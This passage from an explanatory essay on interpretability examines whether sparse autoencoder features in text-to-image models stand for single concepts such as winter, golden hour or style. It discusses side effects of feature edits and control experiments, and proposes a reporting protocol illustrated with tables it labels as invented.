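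Editing the T5 vectors does not change how the two other text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5 represent the woman in the prompt. These encoders might therefore preserve her sex even if the T5 edit pushes towards a man. Giving them an empty prompt would remove this influence. Training a new SAE on all three encoders would not be a good substitute, since many features of the one that Olson and colleagues trained had no clear meaning.

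Finally, the experimenter can retrain the SAE on prompts with equal numbers of bearded women, bearded men, women without beards and men without beards, so that beards no longer correlate with sex. If the new SAE has a feature that adds a beard without changing the person's sex, the old SAE had probably merged the two concepts. But the new feature could also result from random differences between training runs, since Xu and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. To check, the experimenter should train several SAEs on both the original and the balanced prompts and compare how often such a feature appears.

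If the new SAE merges the concepts again, the encoder may not separate them, or the SAE may have missed a direction that does. A linear probe can help determine which is true. The experimenter trains it on only the encoder's vectors to distinguish bearded from clean-shaven men, then tests it on women. If it also works on women, the vectors contain information about beards that doesn't depend on sex, and the SAE failed to isolate it.

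Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Plain words | Feature edit, other image network | Feature edit, retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| the SAE merged the concepts | no side effect | side effect | no side effect |
| the text encoder never separated them | side effect | side effect | side effect |
| the image network draws them together | side effect | no side effect, unless this network learned the same association | side effect |

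For the green dog, the image network is the most likely cause. Photographs of green dogs are rare, and many of the green dogs in the network's training pictures were probably drawings. If so, the prompt "a photo of a green dog" should also produce an image that looks like a cartoon. T5 is a more plausible cause for the beard than for the dog, because text associates beards with men at least as strongly as pictures do.

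### Winter with bare trees, golden hour with landscapes

For winter, bare trees count as a side effect only if they appear in a scene that had no trees, not if existing trees lose their leaves, so "a harbour with fishing boats" is a suitable prompt. For golden hour, "a woman reading in a kitchen" works well because warm, low light can enter a kitchen without hills or fields appearing.

The following numbers are invented. They give the share of pictures that contain the unwanted content. The strength of each edit is set so that winter or golden hour is equally visible in all the edited pictures.

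| Run | Winter harbour: bare trees | Golden-hour kitchen: landscape |
|---|---|---|
| original prompt | 2% | 3% |
| concept added in plain words | 6% | 34% |
| feature edit, first image network | 41% | 36% |
| feature edit, second image network | 38% | 5% |
| feature edit, retrained SAE, first image network | 7% | 35% |

The winter results suggest that the feature combines winter with trees. Describing winter in plain words rarely adds trees, so the encoder and the first image network can produce a harbour in winter without them. The feature adds trees in both image networks, and the problem almost disappears after retraining. The new training prompts would need to include harbours, kitchens and deserts in winter, as well as bare or dead trees in July.

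The golden-hour results suggest that the first image network is the source of the added landscapes. Plain words add a landscape about as often as the feature does, and retraining makes no difference. The second network receives the same edited vectors but rarely draws a landscape. A better SAE would not help here, although the feature still fails the writing requirement in the first network.

If the second network had also added a landscape in about a third of the pictures, the cause would be less clear. The experimenter could train a landscape probe on the encoder's vectors, using prompts that don't mention golden hour, and apply it to "a woman reading in a kitchen at golden hour". If the probe detects a landscape, the encoder has added one to the representation. If it doesn't, the two image networks probably share the association. CLIP seems more likely than T5 to add a landscape, because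 it learned to match captions with pictures, and many pictures captioned "golden hour" show landscapes.

Retraining can also remove only part of the side effect, for example by lowering it from 41 to 20 percent for the winter harbour. The old SAE would then account for about half of it. With plain words still at 6 percent, the rest would more likely come from a second, weaker merger than from the image network.

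### Style and light in different parts of the image network

SAEs inside the image network show what happens to style and lighting after the network processes the prompt. If style and lighting have separate features there, the network can change one without the other, so a prompt feature's side effects are more likely to be avoidable.

Surkov and colleagues looked for the parts of SDXL Turbo that control different aspects of a picture. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. They removed the contribution of each block in turn, on five prompts, and found that four had the largest effects. They then trained separate SAEs on the changes each of these four makes to the image vectors, using 1.5 million prompts and 384 million vectors per block.

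Removing block down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Removing up.0.0 mostly affected local details, and removing up.0.1 took away most of the colour and texture. The effect of mid.0 was hard to describe. These descriptions are based on looking at a small number of pictures, but two measurements on the SAE features partly support them.

To measure texture, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from an empty prompt with a single feature switched on in the block, then calculated each picture's CLIP similarity to the word "texture". To measure colour, they calculated the distance between the colours of the pixels where a feature was active and the average colour of those areas. A smaller distance means that the feature responds to areas of similar colour.

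| Block | Suggested role | Texture similarity | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | unclear | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | local detail | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| random pictures | none | 0.13 | 90.7 |

The features of up.0.1 have the highest average texture similarity, at 0.20, and the lowest average colour distance. That similarity is high, since real photographs of textures score 0.18. But colour distance varies a lot between features, with a standard deviation of about 21 in up.0.1 and 15 to 17 in the other blocks. The other blocks' averages are only 11 to 13 higher than that of up.0.1, so many of their features are as closely tied to colour as those in up.0.1.

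Further evidence comes from the experiment in which Surkov and colleagues moved features between paired pictures, such as the pig and the bunny. For each of nine kinds of edit, they took 20 to 47 examples and selected the features that differed most between the two pictures. For changes of colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from up.0.1. For changes to objects, poses and other content, more came from up.0.0 than from any other block. Few came from the composition block, down.2.1, for any kind of edit, although its features had strong effects when the researchers tried them by hand.

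The edits in up.0.1 were also fairly local. At a strength of 5, changing one feature altered the pixels by an average of 68.6 in the areas where it was active and 21.9 where it was inactive. For down.2.1, the figures were 101.4 and 78.7. The table's caption gives the two areas in the opposite order, but the text describes stronger effects inside the active areas, which also makes more sense.

Style and lighting both seem to be in the block up.0.1, so differences between blocks don't separate them. For a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, the nine most active features in this block included one for illumination, two for shadows, one for animal hair and several for glowing lights in the background. Surkov and colleagues found that reducing and increasing one of these features often had opposite effects, such as more light and more shadow. These results suggest that the block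 has separate features for light and texture. However, this is only one prompt, and they did not measure whether the light features also changed the style.

Style features also appear outside this block. The composition block has one for cartoons and another for anime, perhaps because these styles change the shapes of faces and bodies as well as their surfaces. "Style" may therefore be too broad a label for a single feature, since sepia could mostly affect colour while a cartoon style also affects the layout. The cartoon-like green dog could involve either block.

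### A style feature that needs the right prompt

The effect of a style feature in Flux can depend on the subject. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the image vectors of Flux.1 Schnell, a version that can generate a picture in one step. They mostly studied layer 18, about halfway through the model. One feature responded to anime pictures, and adding its direction changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

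This feature may be monosemantic on its strongest examples, but it can't add anime to an arbitrary picture. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that later layers have little effect when a feature doesn't fit the representation from earlier layers. Testing one style on a compatible prompt could therefore make a feature look more general than it is. The same risk applies to prompt features, so a lighting feature that works on forests should also be tested on kitchens and portraits.

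The edit may have failed partly because they added the direction only at the layer on which they had trained the SAE. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 18 of Flux, but they added a feature's direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, which they found gave high-quality results. Their SAE and examples were different, so the comparison doesn't show whether repeating the edit at later layers would have turned "A person" into an anime character.

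The kind of dictionary also affects which concepts get features. Shabalin and colleagues inspected their SAE features and found that they mostly stood for concrete things such as hats and faces. Another method, ITDA, builds its dictionary from selected activation vectors instead of learning directions through training. Its features more often stood for colours, textures and regions of the image. A language model rated the two kinds of features about equally easy to interpret. An SAE can therefore score well on interpretability and still have few features for style or light.

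### Suppressing one style with one feature

Xu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a single feature can affect a style separately from other content. They used two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and ten styles, including Van Gogh, watercolour, mosaic and pop art. For each style, they chose the SAE feature whose share of total activation was highest compared with its share in the other nine styles. During generation, they multiplied the feature's activation by a negative number wherever that activation exceeded a threshold.

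The researchers tested each edit on 40 pictures in the target style, 360 in the other nine styles and 40 with no specified style. As a control, they applied the feature and settings chosen for a different style.

| Image network | Target style no longer recognised | Same measure, wrong feature |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 53.8% | 3.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 44.0% | 1.2% |

Suppressing the wrong features had almost no effect, so suppressing an arbitrary feature is not enough to remove a style. In both networks, the style classifier still recognised at least 90 percent of the other styles, and an object classifier recognised at least 90 percent of the objects. These results are good evidence that some styles have features largely separate from other styles and from the kind of object in the picture.

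The 90 percent figures partly reflect how Xu and colleagues chose the SAEs. For each network, they reported the one out of 15 that suppressed the target style most while meeting this limit. Several others suppressed the style more but usually did more damage. The threshold also protects other styles, because the edit does nothing where the feature is weakly active. In those pictures, an unchanged style shows that the feature responds selectively, but it is little evidence of what the feature's direction would do if the edit were applied.

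Removing a style was also unreliable. In SANA-Sprint, the edit worked well on mosaics but had little effect on Neon Lines, perhaps the closest of the ten styles to a lighting effect. The reverse was true in Nitro-1-PixArt. The same style may depend on one feature in one network and several in another, or the selection method may have missed the best feature.

The object classifier can't detect a change of lighting. If removing the Van Gogh style from a picture of a horse also turned night into day, the classifier would still recognise a horse and count the object as preserved. The steering benchmark by Xu and colleagues doesn't test for lighting changes either. Its target attributes cover colour, material, texture, local appearance and the state or shape of an object, but not lighting or season. Colours and textures were easier to change with one feature than states and shapes, which suggests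 that surface properties are among the easier ones to isolate.

The benchmark also shows why a well-chosen feature can still have side effects. To find a feature for "red dress", Xu and colleagues either searched for the complete phrase or first subtracted the meaning of "dress" to focus the search on the colour. Subtraction increased the average target gain in all 45 comparisons. It reduced the average change outside the target for 8 of 15 dictionaries in SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 in Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased it for all 15 in the slower SANA model.

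Their explanation is that the search selects a feature by the pictures that activate it, but the side effects depend on the feature's decoder direction. The golden-hour feature in the first example has this problem.

### When style and layout enter the picture

Style and composition can also separate over the course of image generation. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate SAEs on three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the beginning, middle and end of this process. To change the style, they added the direction of one style-related feature at every location in the picture. To change the composition, they raised an object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere.

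Edits to the composition worked only early in the process. Style edits worked in the middle and left the composition unchanged. Near the end, edits could change only small details of texture. The SAE features predicted the layout surprisingly well even before the first drawing step was complete, when the model's estimate of the final picture still showed nothing recognisable.

This suggests starting a golden-hour edit after the layout has formed, so that the light could change without a landscape appearing in the kitchen. Starting late, much as SAEdit's schedule does, is useful for editing. But it is misleading as a test of the feature, because the image network may no longer be able to add a landscape even if the feature's direction contains both golden hour and a landscape. A test for merged concepts should therefore apply the edit from the first step, then repeat it with a later start.

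The same problem limits what we can learn from edits inside the image network. If a lighting feature in up.0.1 adds warm light but no landscape, its direction may encode only lighting, or the block may be unable to change the composition. This result doesn't show that the network would separate golden hour from landscapes when processing a prompt.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* measures more precisely when a feature acts. Its SAE covers the whole image-generation process at once, and its training input leaves out whatever a linear model can predict from the previous sampled step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64 percent of its features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between sampled steps, compared with 4 percent for an SAE trained on the unprocessed vectors.

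To test these features, the researchers took 290 pairs of prompts and switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known points in the process. Using the five features that changed most, they identified the right point in 60 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance, but five features were not enough to identify the kind of edit. The method can therefore help show whether a landscape enters the picture before the golden light does, but a difference in timing wouldn't show that the two have separate features.

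## Controls the claim has to beat

Suppose 60 of 200 features from a prompt SAE pass both the reading test and the writing test. Judging this result requires controls, which are other directions put through the same tests. If 55 of 200 random directions also pass, the tests were too easy and training the SAE contributed almost nothing. If 60 of 200 neurons in the text encoder pass, the encoder already has single-concept units, and an SAE wasn't needed to find them.

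### Random directions

Olson and colleagues included random vectors in their study of DINOv2, a network that turns photographs into vectors. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and WordNet, which arranges these classes in a tree. Killer whales and grey whales, for instance, both belong to the branch for whales. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it, found the smallest branch that contains all of them, and calculated

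coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all classes in the branch)

A feature that is active on every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on one kind of warship, the smallest branch has to contain both animals and ships, and the coverage falls almost to zero.

| Kind of direction | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
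| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

SAE features reached almost complete coverage about 80 times as often as random vectors, far too often for chance. Only about one in a thousand SAE features did so, however, counted over 40 layers that include early ones where the SAEs were hardly active. A feature that is active on a single class automatically gets a coverage of 1, but at layer 36, 90 features completely covered a group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

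The zero successes among the original units are weaker evidence. There are only an eighth as many of these units as random vectors, so at the random vectors' rate we would expect 0.75 successes, and zero is unremarkable. The units also appear to be the coordinates of DINOv2's vectors, 1,536 at each layer, rather than its neurons. Such coordinates have no special status, so we would expect them to fail.

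The result only partly applies to prompts. Photographs of two kinds of whale have little in common as raw pixels, so a direction that groups them reflects something the network has learned. But prompts about winter mostly share a word, and any direction close to that word's vector will group them. There is also no agreed hierarchy of classes for season, lighting or style. Coverage concerns only which inputs activate a feature, not how the feature changes a picture. Olson and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors for the SAE they trained on Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

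A plain random vector is also a weak control. About half of all inputs would typically activate it unless a threshold removes most of them, so it can hardly respond to whales alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the comparison fairer by training SAEs in which one part stays random. The SAEs had 73,728 features and were trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder is trained. In another, the encoder rows stay random. A milder version lets the decoder directions change as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values is at least 0.8.

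| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder rows random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| score for editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The two rows come from different kinds of SAE. The gaps were even smaller on other measures. Automatic descriptions predicted when a feature would be active with an accuracy of 0.90 for ordinary features and 0.87 for near-random ones. Guessing gives 0.50. When a classifier could use only the single best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, learned and random directions both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

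Directions in the near-random version may still have learned a great deal, so a tie with it doesn't necessarily count against an ordinary SAE. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Fully random directions are the stricter control. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but their editing score of 0.6 is still surprisingly high. One likely reason is that the editing test swaps a whole set of activations at once, for instance to change the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language French. Many random directions can add up to almost any vector, and steering with a whole phrase has the same weakness. A single random direction should hardly ever add winter to a picture, so the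 single-feature writing test ought to separate learned from random directions much better than these measures do.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in real text are, TopK recovered 43 percent. Three other kinds of SAE recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common directions. These results are fairly reassuring for most prompt studies, which use TopK SAEs, but those SAEs could still miss a rare concept such as golden hour, which few captions mention.

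To run this control on a prompt encoder, an experimenter would train another SAE on the same prompts with its directions frozen at random values. Korznikov and colleagues include an option to draw these directions with the same covariance as the real vectors. That would suit prompts, because the random directions would then vary in the same ways as the prompt vectors.

### An untrained encoder

A feature can reflect patterns in the prompts rather than anything the text encoder has learned. Experimenters can check this by replacing the text encoder's weights with random numbers, training an SAE on the resulting vectors and repeating the reading test.

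Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs from trained and random versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then measured how well the descriptions predicted which words activate the features. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. When each word got a new random vector every time it occurred, the score fell almost to chance.

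That drop suggests that random networks do so well because they still give the same word a similar vector each time, which lets an SAE find a direction for it. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks were mostly active on one or a few words at every depth, while features of trained networks responded to more varied words in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the features of a trained and a random Pythia-70M and found little similarity.

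An SAE on an untrained CLIP encoder would very probably have a feature for the word "winter", and that feature would pass any reading test that only compares "a tree in winter" with "a bowl of oranges". It should fail on "a snowy January morning" and "un arbre en hiver", because random weights don't connect these words with winter. Only prompts like these, which evoke winter without using the English word, can provide evidence of a learned concept.

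Heap and colleagues also kept the trained word vectors and randomized the other weights. In CLIP, this control would show how much the later layers contribute, since the trained word vectors may already place "January" close to "winter".

An untrained prompt encoder doesn't work as a control for the writing test, because the image network learned to use vectors from the trained encoder and would draw nothing meaningful from random ones. It is also hard to predict how well an untrained encoder would do on the reading test. CLIP's text encoder has about 120 million parameters, like the small Pythia models in which the random networks did worse, while the T5 encoder in Flux has nearly 5 billion. Heap and colleagues tested only language models, and Olson and colleagues don't report testing an untrained version of their text encoder.

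### The encoder's own neurons

Each of the 12 blocks in CLIP's text encoder has 3,072 neurons, the same as the number of features in Kim and Ghadiyaram's smallest SAE. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's running vector. A neuron therefore has an activation and a direction, like an SAE feature, and an experimenter can run the same tests on it without training anything.

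This control would have seemed easy to beat a few years ago. Cammarata recalls that in the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, which used a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. Cammarata argues that neurons look much more interpretable in modern models studied with better tools. In the essay, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are "not yet understood". Cammarata also warns that these shares depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The same two choices affect every pass rate for SAE features.

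Other studies of language models support the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, though some were truly polysemantic.

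One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why reading and writing need separate scores. Shone and Dunlap found that it adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It would fail the reading requirement because the texts that activate it mix computer security with the Bible. It might still pass the writing requirement because it adds the same name in both cases, but only if a name with two unrelated uses counts as one concept.

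Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons steered language models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In a text-to-image model, SAE features have so far been more interpretable than neurons. Shabalin and colleagues compared an SAE with 64,000 features to the neurons at layer 18 of Flux. A vision-language model described the image areas that activate each unit most strongly, then judged whether other images fit the description. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few scored extremely well. However, the test covered the image network rather than prompt representations, and it used only the strongest examples.

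CLIP's text encoder is small and dates from 2021, so we can't infer how its neurons behave from results on large language models or Flux. Olson and colleagues don't report a comparison between features and neurons for their text encoder. Such a comparison should use random samples of equal size. Comparing the best of 49,152 features with the best of 3,072 neurons would favor the features, because a search through sixteen times as many candidates will find a better one even if the typical candidate is no better.

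### Average differences and plain words

A direction for winter doesn't require an SAE. The experimenter can subtract one average of prompt vectors from another, as Ekin and Gandelsman did:

m = (average with winter) − (average without winter)

Adding m to a prompt gives a writing test, and measuring how far a new prompt's vector points along m gives a reading test. This control rules out the idea that the SAE was needed to find the concept. If m produces as much winter as the feature does but changes less of the rest of the picture, this suggests the feature's direction contains something besides winter.

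The averages depend on the choice of prompts. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 winter prompts mention snow, winter is (1, 0) and snow is (0, 1). If the other prompts mention neither, m is (1, 0.9), so adding it adds almost as much snow as winter. An absorbed SAE feature would do better here, since its direction is still (1, 0). Matched pairs such as "a harbour" and "a harbour in winter" remove most of the problem and make m a much harder control to beat.

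Ekin and Gandelsman ran this control on T5, where their directions changed whole scenes and styles more than SAEdit did. Kim and Ghadiyaram's comparison variants are similar to this control, but for CLIP. Both tests compared a direction with a group of SAE features, so they don't show how m compares with a single feature. Xu and colleagues compared single features with a direction computed from paired pictures, but inside an image network.

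The simplest control is to add "in winter" to the prompt, as in the search for the cause of a side effect. To compare the two methods at equal strength, the experimenter can mix the vectors of the prompts with and without those words, adjusting the proportions until winter is as visible as in the feature edit. Olson and colleagues don't report any pictures made by adding the feature's label to the prompt. Xu and colleagues included rewritten prompts, but again only for features of the image network.

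A keyword search for "winter" also serves as a control for the reading test. In the invented test with six groups of 100 prompts, the search finds the 100 prompts that use the word for the season, wrongly flags the 100 that use it in another sense, and misses the 200 other prompts about winter.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| keyword search | 50% | 33% |
| feature A, threshold 2 | 58% | 42% |
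| feature B, threshold 2 | 93% | 80% |

Feature A, which had looked excellent in the simple test, is only slightly better than a keyword search that takes a second to write.

### A second training run

An SAE starts training from random weights, so some of its features may be accidents of the starting point. Retraining it with a different seed shows which features recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several layers of three language models. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, which are the most common kind for prompts, depended more on the seed than the older kind with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity.

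The experimenter matches each feature from one run to the most similar direction in the other run's dictionary. Among 49,152 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. A threshold such as 0.7 therefore excludes most chance matches, though real prompt vectors are more similar to each other than random ones are.

A feature can return in every run without being monosemantic. If nearly all winter prompts mention snow, every run will tend to learn the same merged feature, because it lowers the training loss each time. With a corpus of 4,000 prompts, memorised phrases may return as well. Changing the prompts along with the seed would expose both problems. Conversely, a winter feature that appears in only one of five runs may still pass every test. It would then be a usable direction for winter, but we could no longer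 say that SAEs reliably discover it. Paulo and Belrose similarly conclude that an SAE divides up the vectors in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

Their results come from language models. The test would be quick to run on text encoders, since the largest SAE of Tian and colleagues took less than an hour to train. Olson and colleagues do not report training theirs with a second seed.

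### The wider dispute over SAEs

These controls grew out of a broader argument about whether SAEs are worth using. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks, including results that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They also cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a sparse probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few selected features, as in the test above where random directions did as well as learned ones.

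Both studies are about language models, and mainly about whether SAEs are useful. A feature could stand for winter alone and still detect winter worse than a classifier trained on labels, for instance because of absorption. Poor generalisation is stronger evidence against the claim about single concepts, because a feature that works on one kind of text and fails on another has probably picked up something narrower than its label, such as a phrase or a topic.

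Arad and colleagues give the main reply in the title of a 2025 paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as separating features that become active in response to a concept from features that produce the concept when someone changes them. On this view, some of the disappointing results come from choosing features by their activations and then using them to steer. The same mistake is easy to make with prompts, where most search methods start from activations. This reply supports claims about a well-chosen minority of features, but not the claim that a typical feature stands for one concept. An experimenter who selects features by their effects also has to confirm those effects on new prompts.

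In their study of CLIP's image encoder (CVPR 2026), Kulkarni and colleagues scored every feature for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measures how well the feature fits its best label from a list of 1,197 visual concepts. The steerability score measures how close in meaning that label is to the word that steering produced.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
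| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Four fifths of the features were therefore low in at least one respect. But "low" means below the average for this SAE, so many features had to be low however good the SAE was. With these cut-offs, 17.0 percent would be high in both even if the two properties were unrelated. The observed 18.8 percent is close to that, which fits the weak link already seen between a clear meaning and a matching effect.

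Kulkarni and colleagues also looked for missing concepts. They had trained the SAE on ImageNet pictures. It had at least one feature for 96 percent of the 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 73 and 55 percent of the concepts in two longer lists related to ImageNet, and for 28 percent of 20,000 common English words. Each feature gets only one label, so a feature labeled with one word doesn't count for other words with similar meanings, and many common words name nothing that a picture can show. Still, 65,536 features didn't guarantee one for every listed concept, and a prompt SAE could likewise have no feature for golden hour.

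To fix this, the researchers kept the best 30,000 features and added units trained for named concepts. The added units were more interpretable than the kept features (0.323 compared with 0.238) but slightly less steerable (0.219 compared with 0.252). The comparison favored the kept features, because the researchers had selected them by the same two scores. All of this work used an image encoder. Even UnCLIP, the image generator they steered, took its guidance from a picture's vectors, not from a prompt.

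Some of the strongest critics make limited claims. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues argue that the usual average scores can't show the difference between what SAEs find on trained networks and what they find on random ones, but they don't claim that there is no difference.

### A protocol for reporting

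Testing a claim about SAE features in general requires a random sample of features. If the claim is about seasons, lighting and styles, the test requires listing such concepts in advance and counting how many have a feature that passes. The steps below test the general claim, and their numbers are suggestions.

1. Draw 200 features at random from those that are active on at least 20 prompts in a large new collection. Report how many features fall below this limit.
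2. Label each feature from examples across its whole range of activation. Write down which consequences belong to the concept, and don't change the label afterwards.
3. Fix the pass marks before testing. For reading, a feature might need 90 percent precision on a balanced set of prompts that includes synonyms, other languages and misleading uses of the word. For writing, it might need to raise the target attribute by 30 percentage points, while no off-target attribute rises by more than 5 points above its level with plain words.
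4. Choose the strength of the edit on one set of prompts and test it on another.
5. Put 200 neurons and 200 features from an SAE with frozen random directions through the same steps. Add 200 features from an SAE on an untrained encoder for the reading test only. Whoever writes the labels shouldn't know which kind of unit they are looking at.
6. For each feature that passes, compare its edit with an average difference, and check whether the feature returns with another seed and other prompts.
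7. Report the share that passes reading, writing and both, for every kind of unit, with a margin of error.

An invented set of results shows how to read such a report.

| Kind of unit | Reading | Writing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 52% | 31% | 24% |
| neurons | 38% | 33% | 19% |
| SAE with random directions | 45% | 4% | 2% |
| SAE on an untrained encoder | 21% | not possible | not possible |

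With 200 units of each kind, the 24 percent pass rate for SAE features on both tests together has a margin of error of about 6 points. SAE features beat random directions by 22 points on both tests together, so the learned directions matter. On the reading test alone, the lead is 7 points with a margin of about 10, so a paper that reported only which prompts activate the features could not show that the learned directions matter. The lead over neurons on both tests together is 5 points with a margin of about 8. These results would support the claim that roughly a quarter of the sampled features stand for single concepts, but not that SAE features do so more often than the encoder's own neurons.
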